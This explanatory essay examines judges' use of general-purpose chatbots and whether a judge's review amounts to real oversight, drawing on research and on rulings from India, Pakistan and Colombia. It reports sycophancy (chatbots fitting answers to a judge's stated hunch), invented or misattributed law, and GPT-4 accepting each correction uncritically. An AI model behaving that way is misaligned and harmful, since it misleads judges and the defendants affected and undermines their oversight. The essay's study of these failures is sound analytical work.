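# Judges who consult general-purpose chatbots, and what their experience shows about human oversight of AI advice

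## How judges reach decisions and where chatbots enter the work

Since 2023, judges in many countries have put questions from their cases to general-purpose chatbots, which are conversational AI products sold for any use, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot. They have asked about bail, the meaning of words in sentencing rules, points of law and how to phrase rulings. Courts that permit this usually defend it by saying that a human judge checks the output and makes the decision. An arrangement in which a person must review an AI system's output before it takes effect is generally called a *human in the loop*. How much protection it gives depends a good deal on the nature of judicial work and on how a chatbot produces its text.

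### What judges decide, and who writes it down

Bail in the US federal courts is a convenient example, though other countries differ in detail. At a bail hearing, the judge decides whether a person charged with a crime will wait for trial at home or in jail, which requires predicting what that person would do if released. The first hearing comes within about a day of arrest and charge, and the judge has only basic facts. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Initial Hearing* lists how long the defendant has lived in the area, whether family live nearby, any criminal record, any threats to witnesses and the possible danger to the community. U.S. Courts' *Pretrial Release and Detention in the Federal Judiciary* describes a general presumption of release, which the government can overcome only by proving that the defendant is dangerous or likely to flee. Even then, according to U.S. Courts, the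 judge may still order release under restrictions.

Sentencing follows a finding of guilt. According to U.S. Courts, the judge may consider the trial evidence, information from the pretrial services officer and the lawyers on both sides, and the guidelines of the U.S. Sentencing Commission. The sentence can combine prison, a fine and repayment to victims. Because the guidelines attach consequences to particular findings, the length of a prison term can depend on how the judge interprets one word.

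A written ruling sets out the facts the judge accepts, the law that applies to them and the result. Preparing one can take a lot of work. In *Judging AI*, an account of his own experiments with AI, US district judge Rodriguez (2025) describes a challenge to a Texas election law with about 80 witnesses, nearly 1,000 exhibits and more than 5,000 pages of transcript. There was no jury, so he had to make the findings of fact himself.

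Judges rarely do such work alone. A judge's office, known as *chambers*, includes law clerks and interns who research, summarise evidence and draft. When Rodriguez timed his own staff on summaries of testimony, they took much longer than the usual estimate of an hour for 25 pages, while an AI tool returned a summary within seconds. A clerk can bring a chatbot's output into a case even if the judge never uses one. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), which covers judges in England and Wales, makes them personally responsible for material produced in their name and tells them to discuss AI use with their staff.

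Judges generally have to give reasons for their decisions. In *R. v. R.E.M.* (2008), the Supreme Court of Canada said that a trial judge's reasons serve to explain the decision to the parties, make the judge accountable to the public and allow a higher court to review the decision. The court had already said in *R. v. Sheppard (C.)* (2002) that the losing party needs reasons to know why he or she lost and whether an appeal is worth bringing.

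On appeal, a higher court looks for mistakes, normally by working from the trial record and the judge's reasons without hearing the witnesses again. It corrects errors of law but disturbs findings of fact only where an error is plain and affects the result. In *R.E.M.*, the Supreme Court restored guilty verdicts after a lower appeal court had found the trial judge's reasons deficient. It told appeal courts to read reasons with deference and in light of the whole record. This deference matters for AI advice because an appeal court has little basis for examining a chatbot's influence on a finding of fact if the reasons do not mention it. The English guidance does not generally require judges to describe their preparatory work.

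### How a chatbot produces an answer

General-purpose chatbots run on large language models. During *pretraining*, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word across huge amounts of text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) stresses that nobody has labelled the statements in that text true or false. Developers then adjust the model using human ratings of its answers and scores on tests. When a judge types a question, the model computes a probability for each possible next word (strictly, each *token*, which may be part of a word). The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The model does not look anything up unless the developer has connected it to a search system.

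This is why a chatbot can invent a court case. Spelling follows consistent patterns, so models rarely misspell, but a stranger's birthday follows no pattern. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) formalize this in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the research paper behind OpenAI's post. They consider using the model to sort statements into valid ones and errors, and prove that its error rate when generating text is at least about twice its error rate when sorting, less some small corrections. If no pattern separates true statements from false ones, the model sorts them badly and therefore also generates false ones. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained should give false answers on at least 20% of birthdays.

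A case citation follows a regular pattern of two surnames, a volume number, a series of law reports and a page number, which a language model can reproduce easily. But the numbers assigned to each case are arbitrary, and those for an obscure case may appear in the training text once or never. The model can then produce a correctly formatted citation to a case that does not exist. False content that a model presents as fact is usually called *hallucination*.

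Later training could in principle teach a model to answer "I don't know". But most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so guessing raises a model's score. OpenAI illustrates this with two of its 2025 models on a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24% of the questions right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. gpt-5-thinking-mini got nearly as many right, 22%, but only 26% wrong, and declined to answer 52%. Newer models have replaced both, so the figures don't show current error rates, but they support OpenAI's view that hallucination is not inevitable, since a model can abstain.

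The same question can also get different answers. The main reason is that the software usually *samples*, which means it picks each word at random, weighted by probability. A setting called temperature controls this, and at zero the software always picks the most likely word. In practice, even that does not make answers repeatable. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces the remaining variation to how busy the server is. The provider processes many users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the chip adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can give a slightly different total. If two candidate words are nearly tied, that difference can change which one the software picks, and the rest of the answer then builds on that word.

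In law, this variation can change which side a model says should win. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) took 500 US federal appeals in which one judge had dissented and had a model condense each into the facts and the best arguments for both sides. They then asked three models to pick the winner, giving each model the identical text 20 times at temperature zero. Claude 3.5 changed its choice at least once on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. These are 2024 models, and the researchers deliberately chose hard cases. A legal expert who read pairs of opposite answers found no unsound analysis in them, only different weighing of the arguments. A judge who asks once therefore sees one answer, with no sign that the model could have given the opposite one.

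A *legal AI tool* connects a language model to a database of statutes and cases. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) likens a model working from its training alone to a student taking a closed-book exam, and a legal AI tool to a student taking an open-book one. If someone asks for the year of an obscure decision, the model alone may generate a realistic-looking year. A legal AI tool first searches the database for the case, then gives the model the text it finds along with the question, and the model uses both to write its answer. Engineers call this *retrieval-augmented generation*. Many general-purpose chatbots can now search the web too, so they differ less from legal AI tools than they did in 2023. Much of the remaining difference is in the quality of the collection they search.

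According to *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026), retrieval tools tend to misuse real documents, for instance by citing law from the wrong period, whereas earlier systems made cases up. In an example from Magesh and colleagues, the commercial research tool Lexis+ AI answered a question about abortion law with the test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the US Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. The test does come from *Casey*, so a judge who checked only that the case existed would have found nothing wrong. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) therefore argues for checking whether the source supports the claim. The problem has persisted in tools newer than those of 2024. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) found unsupported claims in retrieval systems built on GPT-5, and the systems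 it tested generally had trouble with questions that rested on a false premise.

### Five uses, from least to most influential

Judges' questions to chatbots fall roughly into five kinds, listed here by how directly the answer can affect the outcome. The examples are invented.

1. Looking up a fact: "How long is the bus ride from Millbrook to the courthouse?"
2. Asking what a word means: "In ordinary English, is a box cutter a weapon?"
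3. Asking what the law is: "May a tenant in this state withhold rent when the heating fails?"
4. Summarising or drafting: "Summarise this testimony and draft the background section of my ruling."
5. Asking how the case should come out: "Given these facts, should I grant bail?"

The order is a rule of thumb. A defendant's excuse for missing a hearing may depend on a bus timetable, and a summary that leaves out one witness can determine the outcome of a case without recommending anything. Official advice also departs from the order. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary lists summarising as a potentially useful task, provided the judge takes care that the summary is accurate, but recommends against using AI for legal research or analysis.

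American judges are less wary of using AI for research. ABA Journal's *How do judges use generative AI* quotes Scott Schlegel, a Louisiana appeal judge who uses AI for legal research and to summarise testimony, but not to make decisions. He advises colleagues to treat it like a first-year law clerk and double-check everything. Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026) reports that another judge used an AI tool during a hearing to research a question that had just come up, which cannot have left much time to check the answer.

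That line is hard to hold because a draft contains decisions. After publishing his ruling in the Texas election case, Rodriguez asked a document-review tool running Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write findings and legal conclusions on one of the claims. Only two or three of the twelve pages were relevant. The draft applied the same constitutional test he had, but he suspected this was only because the plaintiffs, who favoured that test, had filed more briefs. A judge who read the draft before deciding would have seen the right test, with no sign that the tool might have chosen it for a bad reason.

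### Faults of the reader and faults of the model

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two forms of it from aviation and monitoring work, overlooking problems the system failed to flag and acting on incorrect advice it gave. Chatbots may make this bias worse because their advice comes with a fluent explanation, and *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that such explanations make advice more credible. People also make the opposite mistake of ignoring correct advice, called *algorithm aversion*, which *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) treats as the other end of the same scale.

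*Anchoring* is the pull of a first number, answer or draft on later judgment. Rodriguez, like many writers, conflates it with automation bias, but the two differ because a judge can check a chatbot's answer carefully, reject it, and still end up closer to it than before.

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to fit its answer to what the user seems to believe or want. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026) summarises earlier research, which mostly attributes the tendency to training on human ratings, because raters may favour answers that agree with them. A typical test adds "I think the answer is X" to a question and records whether the model's answer changes. Sycophancy can be harder to notice in legal consultations. In *DLawBench* (2026), a test built on simulated consultations, models sometimes took the client's story as their premise and then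 used real legal knowledge to support it.

A *framing effect* is a change in the answer caused by the wording of the question when the facts and the law stay the same. *FramingQA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from sycophancy by its source. A framing effect comes from an assumption in the question, even if the user voices no opinion and applies no pressure. A single sentence can cause both framing effects and sycophancy.

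In an invented bail case, a man charged with burglary has lived in the county for nine years with his sister's family. He missed one court date in 2022 and has attended every one since. The judge asks in neutral terms whether the file supports detention, and the chatbot answers that it does because the man missed three court dates, though the file shows only one. If the judge detains him without opening the file, the judge has shown automation bias. The chatbot's error had nothing to do with the judge's views, and anyone who checked the file would have caught it.

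Suppose the judge writes, "He looks like a flight risk to me. Do you agree?" The chatbot agrees and cites the missed court date, though it would have favoured release if asked a neutral question. This is sycophancy, and it does no harm if the judge goes back to the file, sees the hearings the man did attend and releases him. A question that states no opinion might also sway the chatbot. Asking "What suggests he will flee?" instead of "What suggests he will return?" could produce a different answer from the same facts. A figure the chatbot proposes can also influence the judge, an effect called anchoring. If it proposes bail of $50,000, a judge who had thought $5,000 was right may settle on $20,000, even if $50,000 seems absurd.

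Automation bias and sycophancy combine when a judge states a hunch, the chatbot agrees and supplies reasons, and the judge treats the agreement as a second opinion. Research on ordinary users, though not on judges, suggests that this danger is real. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites work in which participants trusted sycophantic models more and rated them as less biased. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) cites findings that sycophantic answers make people more confident without necessarily bringing them closer to the truth. Fact-checking the answer gives little protection, because every statement in it may be true. For example, an answer may correctly say that a man missed a court date in 2022 but omit his nine years in the county and the hearings he attended. The judge will notice the omissions only by weighing the file again from the beginning.

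## What a judge's review must achieve to count as oversight

A ruling that a chatbot helped to write takes effect only when a judge signs it. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) compare this kind of required approval to a gate that nothing can pass without. A judge who signs everything still satisfies the requirement. In their view, oversight also requires a person who is prepared and able to step in and change the result. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), Article 14 of the EU AI Act similarly requires someone who can override the system, not merely someone who is present.

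### The conditions and how to test them

The most exact account comes from Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and hold that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if that person has:

- *causal power*, meaning a real ability to change the system's output or its effects (a broken stop button does not count);
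- *epistemic access*, meaning enough knowledge of the situation to see the risk and know what would reduce it;
- *self-control*, meaning the ability to choose a course of action and follow through, which exhaustion or a very dull job can take away;
- *fitting intentions*, meaning a wish to reduce the risk while giving other people's interests proper weight.

On this account, a person who has causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible. Effective oversight therefore consists of moral responsibility and the right intentions. All of these come in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the setting.

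Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, divide the knowledge condition into three steps. The relevant information must be available, and the reviewer must notice it and interpret it correctly. In the invented bail case, the chatbot claimed three missed court dates, but the available file shows only one, in 2022. The judge still has to open the file and decide how much that missed date should count. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for EU institutions, endorses the four conditions, and its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) adds that organisations must give reviewers enough time.

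To count as oversight, a judge's review of a chatbot's advice must meet four conditions that a court could test. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software review, pairs similar conditions with measurable indicators, most of which would work for judges with little change.

| The judge must | A court could test this by |
|---|---|
| be able to tell that an answer is wrong | planting known errors in practice cases and counting how many the judge finds |
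| have time and reason to check | comparing the time judges spend on review with the time a competent review takes |
| form a view that does not come from the chatbot | having judges record a provisional view before they see the answer, and counting disagreements |
| have the power to reject the answer | looking for rules, software or superiors that penalise or prevent rejection |

### Which conditions judges meet

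Judges easily meet the last condition because they can close the chatbot and decide without it, which many reviewers of automated decisions cannot do. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups. Advisers had formal authority to override it, but according to the EDPS, some local managers discouraged or even prohibited overrides. A judge normally has no manager who can dictate the outcome of a case.

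Judges usually have the right intentions, but using a chatbot makes them both user and overseer. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) observes that chatbot companies tell users to check important information, which leaves much of the oversight to the user. Sterz and colleagues warn that combining these roles can create conflicting aims. A judge who uses a chatbot to save time has a motive not to spend that time checking its answer.

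Time varies enormously, from several weeks for a long written ruling to a minute or two in the middle of a hearing.

Whether the judge can recognise a wrong answer depends mostly on the question. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which is about policing, argues that to find an error in a general-purpose AI's analysis, the reviewer must already know the correct analysis or work it out independently, and so must do the work the tool was supposed to save. This seems right for a question such as "should I grant bail?" but too strong for a question about a bus timetable, which anyone can check in a minute. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) offers a more useful rule, which is to look for tasks where people can verify an answer faster than they could produce one. Confirming that a cited case exists easily meets this test, but checking a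 summary for omissions does not, because the judge would have to read all the testimony.

Forming an independent view is the hardest condition for judges to meet, and the hardest for anyone else to observe. Baum and Laux distinguish people who reach a judgment alongside a machine from people who reach it *through* the machine and could not have reached it otherwise. Two judges with the same powers could sign identical rulings even though only one of them had acted as a check on the machine. One remedy is for the judge to decide before consulting the chatbot. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) found that wrong advice did more damage when people saw it before making their own judgment. But a judge who decides first saves no work and gets only a second opinion. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists another remedy,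 which is for the reviewer to give a written reason for agreeing with the machine as well as for disagreeing. A reviewer who has to justify only disagreement will find it easier to agree.

### False security and misplaced blame

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, doubts that rules can bring about these conditions. He examined 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, a restriction that is easy to satisfy with a rubber stamp. Fourteen stress the human's discretion, which does not help much if people override good advice and follow bad advice, as most of the studies he cites suggest. Seven demand "meaningful" human involvement, which usually includes understanding the algorithm, but explanations can make people trust wrong recommendations more.

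Green's larger complaint is that policies giving a person the final say make officials willing to adopt flawed algorithms they would hesitate to let decide alone. If that person cannot correct the algorithm, the policy makes a bad tool acceptable without improving it.

Green's main example is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed sentencing judges to consider COMPAS, a commercial *risk score* that statistically estimates a defendant's chance of reoffending. The court relied on judges to use their discretion, and it upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular because a score is useless if it is not allowed to change any of the sentences it is meant to improve.

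A second opinion can be worth having even when it changes nothing, because it might have changed the result in another case. But anyone who defends a chatbot this way has to accept that it sometimes changes outcomes, and then needs evidence that the changes are improvements. The same goes for a judge who says that a chatbot only confirmed a decision already made.

Green would keep human supervision, but he wants agencies to justify each algorithm in writing, with experiments showing that people can supervise it, and to obtain public approval before using it. This scheme is hard to apply to general-purpose chatbots because a judge can start using one without any agency having decided to adopt it. A court administration that permits their use would have to take on the burden of proof.

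*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a person can take the blame when an automated system fails, and so protect the system, despite having had little control over it. Elish calls this person a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators shut off pumps that were supplying cooling water because they believed there was too much of it. Early headlines blamed human error, although the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank and managers had ignored recurring trouble with the filters.

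Judges match this description only partly, because they can decline to use a chatbot, whereas the operators could not choose a different control room. Judges who paste in an unchecked citation deserve most of the blame they get. The comparison is more convincing if a court supplies the tool, raises caseloads because the tool saves time, and then disciplines a judge for missing an error the judge could not have found in the time left. On Sterz and colleagues' account, such a judge lacked the knowledge that moral responsibility requires, even if the law holds the judge fully responsible. Some evidence suggests that empty oversight also weakens people's sense of responsibility. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which overseers with no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between their own actions and a drone crash.

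### Are judges better supervisors than most?

Defenders of judicial chatbot use can reply that judges are better placed than ordinary operators to oversee AI advice. *Ethical Challenges of Using Artificial Intelligence in Judiciary* (2025) says that final authority stays with human judges, who can assess an AI's output and intervene. Defenders could add that judges are trained and independent, have to give reasons, and face appeal. The theory supports some of this, since Sterz and colleagues list expertise and an obligation to explain oneself among the things that can help oversight. Experience with risk scores also supports some of it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review, *Man and Machine* (2026), concludes that judges override such scores often and show no sign of over-relying on them. Green agrees that judges override risk scores but thinks they mostly do it badly, so frequent overriding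 does not show that their oversight is effective. The evidence also may not apply to chatbots, which give fluent explanations that risk scores lack.

Legal training helps a judge notice a misread statute. It helps less with factual errors, and judges are most likely to consult a chatbot on the points they know least about. Judicial independence, which protects judges from governments and superiors, does not stop them from anchoring on a chatbot's answer.

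Judges must give reasons for their rulings, and writing those reasons out used to make them work through the argument and often discover its gaps. A chatbot can now supply the argument along with the conclusion, so a coherent ruling is weaker evidence than it once was that the judge did the reasoning.

An appeal puts the judge's decision before a second reader, whom few other users of AI advice have to face. But the losing party has to start the appeal. Green objects to rights of later human review because they leave this burden with people whom the decision has already harmed and who may lack the money or knowledge to act. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that the central question is whether the person being judged can still understand and question the decision, which is difficult if nobody has mentioned the chatbot. Appeals also review cases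 one at a time. If a chatbot recommended detention slightly too often, appeals could miss it because each ruling might look defensible on its own. Gaube and colleagues distinguish correcting single outputs from *systemic* oversight, which looks for patterns across many.

### When review reduces errors

Imperfect review can still be useful. Suppose judges put 100 questions to a chatbot, each with a right answer, and the chatbot gets 10 wrong. The judges correct 40% of these, which leaves 6. They also wrongly override 2% of the 90 right answers, which adds 1.8 errors, for a total of 7.8. If the same judges would have made 12 errors without help, the chatbot has improved their work, even though they missed most of its mistakes.

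Now suppose the chatbot gets 20 wrong and the judges review exactly as well as before. They miss 12 errors and add 1.6, for a total of 13.6, which is worse than working alone. In general, if the chatbot gets *w* answers wrong out of 100, and judges catch a share *c* of the wrong answers and override a share *o* of the right ones, then

errors after review = *w*(1 − *c*) + (100 − *w*)*o*.

| Chatbot's wrong answers | Errors missed | Errors added | Total after review | Judges alone |
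|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 4.3 | 12 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 1.8 | 7.8 | 12 |
| 17 | 10.2 | 1.7 | 11.9 | 12 |
| 20 | 12.0 | 1.6 | 13.6 | 12 |

At these rates, the chatbot stops helping once it gets a little over 17 answers wrong. When it gets only 4 wrong, the judges' review slightly increases the number of errors, because they introduce more errors than they correct.

However, the catch rate is unlikely to stay fixed. Sterz and colleagues note that automation bias is especially likely when a system works reliably. If a new model cut the chatbot's errors from 10 to 8, but judges relaxed and caught only 10% of them, the total would rise from 7.8 to about 9. The calculation also gives every error the same weight, whether it is a wrongful detention or a wrong bus time, and assumes that a judge who rejects a wrong answer then finds the right one.

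To know which case holds, a court needs four numbers: the chatbot's error rate on the questions judges ask it, the share of its errors that judges catch, the share of its right answers that they wrongly reject, and the judges' own error rate on the same questions without it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi similarly distinguish three questions about risk scores that must be answered separately: how well a tool predicts, whether it does better than judges, and whether judges decide better with it.

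EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends tracking both the error detection rate and how often people override the system. Override frequency alone would be misleading, because the same frequency can leave different numbers of errors. In the example with 10 wrong answers out of 100, the judges reject 5.8 answers and end up with 7.8 errors. If they rejected the same number at random, they would end up with about 14.6 errors, even if they corrected every wrong answer they rejected.

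Courts seldom know their own error rates. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* measured how often reviewers, with and without AI, rejected invalid requests to rule against a defendant and accepted valid ones. In a separate sample of 92 requests, the researchers found 6 with defects serious enough for rejection, but the court had rejected none of the 92 on the requirements they audited.

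An auditor could establish the answers to those requirements, but many of the questions judges face have no answer that can be established that way. People can at least observe whether a released defendant comes back to court, though not whether a detained one would have. Competent lawyers may continue to disagree about whether a judge read an ambiguous statute correctly. For questions like that, a court can compare rulings made with and without a chatbot to find out whether the chatbot shifts them, but the court cannot count the errors.

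## Rulings in which judges said they had asked a chatbot

A few judges have described in their rulings how they used a chatbot, and some have printed the whole exchange. These rulings show what judges ask, how well they check the answers and what part the answers play in the result, but they can't show how often chatbots mislead judges.

These rulings are also a selected sample, since each judge chose to mention the chatbot. A judge who used one carefully, or who wanted to promote the technology, has more reason to mention it than one who copied an answer in a hurry. Some judges don't disclose using a chatbot even when they see nothing wrong with it. According to SCC Online, an Indian legal publication, Lord Justice Birss of the Court of Appeal of England and Wales reportedly had ChatGPT summarise an area of law and put the paragraph into a judgment. The judgment did not mention ChatGPT,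 and he acknowledged using it only later, at a conference.

The rulings discussed here date from 2023 to 2025, and newer models have since replaced the ones the judges used.

### Bail in India and Pakistan

In *Jaswinder Singh @ Jassi Versus State of Punjab and another* (2023), Judge Anoop Chitkara of India's Punjab and Haryana High Court refused bail to a man on trial over an attack in which one victim died and another lost a finger. Under the heading "Reasoning", he noted that a survivor had named the man as an attacker, that police had recovered a bladed weapon from him, and that he had two previous attempted-murder cases. He added that courts should ordinarily refuse bail to an accused who appears to have acted with cruelty.

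Under a second heading, "Post-reasoning", the order then reports that the judge sought the "worldwide view" by asking ChatGPT what the jurisprudence on bail is "when the assailants assaulted with cruelty". According to the reply, judges may be less inclined to grant bail after a cruel attack, but all defendants are entitled to bail unless there are compelling reasons to deny it, so either side could have quoted it. The reply named no country, statute or case, which left little to check, and the order records no check. The judge also worded the question as if the cruelty were established, although that finding was only provisional, based on evidence gathered before the trial ended.

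He wrote that the reference to ChatGPT expressed no opinion on the merits and told the trial court to ignore it. On his account, ChatGPT's answer could not have changed the outcome. It also added little to the order except the impression that courts elsewhere would agree.

Two days later, a judge in Phalia, Pakistan, went much further by printing a long exchange with GPT-4 in his ruling. In *The State Versus AM (a juvenile)*, Munir (2023) granted bail before arrest to a boy of about 13 accused of trying to rape a nine-year-old at gunpoint. He gave ten reasons, including an unexplained two-day delay in reporting the crime, the boy's clean record and a quarrel between the two families that might have prompted a false accusation. He printed the exchange after these reasons, explaining that he wanted to test the software and that his decision did not rest on its answers.

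The judge corrected GPT-4 on three points of law.

| GPT-4's first answer | The judge's correction | GPT-4's next answer |
|---|---|---|
| Section 12 of the Juvenile Justice System Act governs bail | Section 6 governs it | Accepted the correction, then attributed to section 6 the same rule it had attributed to section 12 |
| The law presumes that children under 12 cannot commit a crime | The age is now 14 | Accepted the correction and named a 2016 amending act |
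| Juveniles cannot get pre-arrest bail for the gravest offences, under section 497 of the criminal procedure code | Section 498 governs it, and courts look for ill will by the complainant or police | Accepted the correction and listed ill will as a ground for bail |

He caught these errors because he already knew the law. A judge who did not know section 498 might have concluded that the boy could not apply at all. The first correction also shows how easily a check can stop too early. GPT-4 changed the section number but kept the rule, and the judge did not say whether the rule was right.

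GPT-4 immediately accepted every correction the judge made, and he told it he was impressed. But the exchange doesn't show whether the model recognised that the corrections were right or would have accepted anything a judge told it. He could have tested this by offering a false correction.

He also asked GPT-4 to help him decide the case. His request listed only points that favoured release: the boy's age, the unexplained delay, the clean record, the low risk of flight, reoffending or tampering with evidence, and the boy's willingness to put up a bond. He left out the gun and the victim's age. GPT-4's answer was that a court "may be inclined to grant bail", subject to conditions. He later asked for the benefits of refusing bail and received those too. When he asked which option was better, the answer recommended neither.

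Despite the three corrections, Munir concluded that the answers showed a "correct appreciation of the settled law" and that courts could place much reliance on AI. The record he printed doesn't support these conclusions. The model had no access to case law, as disclosed in its reply when he asked for precedents, and it gave the correct provision on pre-arrest bail only after he had supplied it. His oversight kept errors out of the result, but he came away with more confidence in the tool than its performance justified.

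Press reports suggested that ChatGPT had helped to decide the case. Soch Fact Check, a Pakistani fact-checking site, obtained the order and found that it had not. The order's text supports that finding, but it is the judge's own account. *AI in Pakistani courts of law* (Iqbal, 2023) recounts that he had also used GPT-4 in an earlier civil case, in which he dismissed an appeal for an injunction in a dispute over a petrol station. Pakistan's Supreme Court has since ruled that AI cannot replace judicial decision-making, according to the Blavatnik School of Government's *AI Integration in Pakistan's Criminal Justice System* (2026).

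### Health coverage in Colombia

On 30 January 2023, Judge Juan Manuel Padilla of Cartagena upheld an order requiring a health insurer to waive a young autistic boy's copayments and pay for transport to therapy. The boy's mother, who was raising him alone in extreme poverty, had brought a *tutela*, a fast claim for the protection of constitutional rights, after the insurer refused to waive the copayments. A lower court had issued the order, and the insurer had appealed.

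The judge added four questions he had asked ChatGPT 3.5, along with its answers, to "extend the arguments" of his decision. He asked whether an autistic minor is exempt from the fees, whether courts should grant tutelas in such cases, whether charging the fee is a barrier to health care, and whether the Constitutional Court had decided similar cases favourably. A yes to any of these questions helped the boy's case. ChatGPT answered yes to the first, third and fourth, though it qualified its answer to the third. To the second, it answered that a court would probably grant the claim if the fees were harming the boy's right to health. It did not name any Constitutional Court decisions.

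Padilla wrote that the purpose was to save drafting time and that he had checked the information. The Constitutional Court later chose the case for review, partly because Colombia had no rules on the matter. Cortés González (2024) wrote the three-judge panel's review, *Sentencia T-323 de 2024*, which found that ChatGPT had named the wrong statute. ChatGPT had attributed the exemption to Law 1753 of 2015, but it came from other health regulations. Because Law 1753 exists, Padilla would have had to look for the exemption in its text, not just look up its number, to find the error.

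In his testimony, Padilla compared using the chatbot to searching a library catalogue, and he also called its output legal doctrine without legal scholars. These descriptions are somewhat inconsistent, because a catalogue entry leads to a document someone can read, while doctrine without an author gives the reader no source to open and nobody to question.

The panel nevertheless held the ruling valid, because the judge had decided before he consulted ChatGPT. His ruling first stated his position, then set out and applied the constitutional provisions and a 2016 precedent, T-674, on nearly identical facts, and turned to ChatGPT only after that. The precedent is better evidence than the sequence of the ruling that ChatGPT did not determine the outcome. It ordered another insurer to provide transport for an autistic child and waive the fees, so the boy would very probably have won without ChatGPT.

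In March 2024, three members of Cortés González's staff put Padilla's questions to ChatGPT again. One gave no background and skipped the question about barriers to health care, one introduced herself as a Colombian labour judge, and one as a Colombian law student. None of them got the plain yes Padilla had received when they asked whether the boy was exempt. The first got the answer that it varied by country, and the other two that it depended on several factors. The "judge" got a yes to the question of whether the Constitutional Court had ruled favourably in similar cases, while the "student" got a more doubtful answer and a warning that the model's information ended in January 2022.

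The panel concluded that the answers depend on what users reveal about themselves, and that printing the questions and answers is therefore only partial disclosure. The conclusion is reasonable, but the test is weak evidence for it. No staff member asked any of Padilla's questions more than once, and chatbots give varying answers to identical text. More than a year had also passed, and OpenAI may have changed the product in that time. To separate the effect of the user's role from these other causes, the staff would have had to ask the questions many times in each role.

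Padilla's record of the conversation may be incomplete. His first printed question does not mention Colombia, yet ChatGPT's answer was about Colombian law. The same question, asked later without background, produced an answer about countries in general. ChatGPT may have inferred the country from the Colombian term for the fees, or Padilla may have typed something earlier in the conversation that he did not print.

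### The test in T-323

The panel decided that judges may ask a general-purpose chatbot for descriptive information, such as what autism is or which sources to consult on an autistic child's right to health, but may not ask it how to resolve a case. It rejected both a ban on chatbots and leaving their use to each judge's discretion. AI may help with administration and documents, and with correcting and summarising text, but it may not replace the judge's reasoning in interpreting facts, weighing evidence, giving reasons or deciding.

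Even a permitted question brings duties with it, which Cortés González groups under three headings.

- Transparency: the judge tells the parties about the tool, explains its abilities and limits, shows where its output appears in the decision and gives reasons for needing it.
- Responsibility: the judge understands the tool and verifies that its information is real, suitable for the case and consistent with the facts and the law.
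- Privacy: the judge protects personal and sensitive data from disclosure to outside systems.

Padilla met only the privacy requirement of this test, because he had entered no personal details. The panel criticised him for asking questions aimed at resolving the case and called his use of the tool improper, but it left the decision in place. It urged all Colombian judges to apply twelve principles, including these three, and ordered the body that administers the courts to issue guidance within four months.

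The distinction between description and judgment is sensible, but some questions involve both. "Is an autistic minor exempt from the fees?" looks like a request for information about the law, but answering it correctly would have decided most of this appeal. A judge applying the test has to consider what would be left to decide after the chatbot answered.

One of the duties may also be impossible to perform. The panel told judges to avoid systems whose inner workings nobody can follow, and to make sure that a system has been trained on recent and relevant data for Colombia. No judge can establish that ChatGPT meets either requirement. Read literally, this duty would prohibit ChatGPT, which the panel declined to do. Cortés González also worried that a judge who has to search for information and then verify it all may end up with more work, which would remove Padilla's stated reason for using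 ChatGPT.

### The meaning of words: *Snell* and *Deleon*

Judge Kevin Newsom of the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit has used chatbots for a narrower purpose. Many American judges read contracts and statutes according to the *ordinary meaning* of their words, which they usually look up in dictionaries. Newsom suggests that language models, trained on huge amounts of everyday text, might also provide evidence of that meaning.

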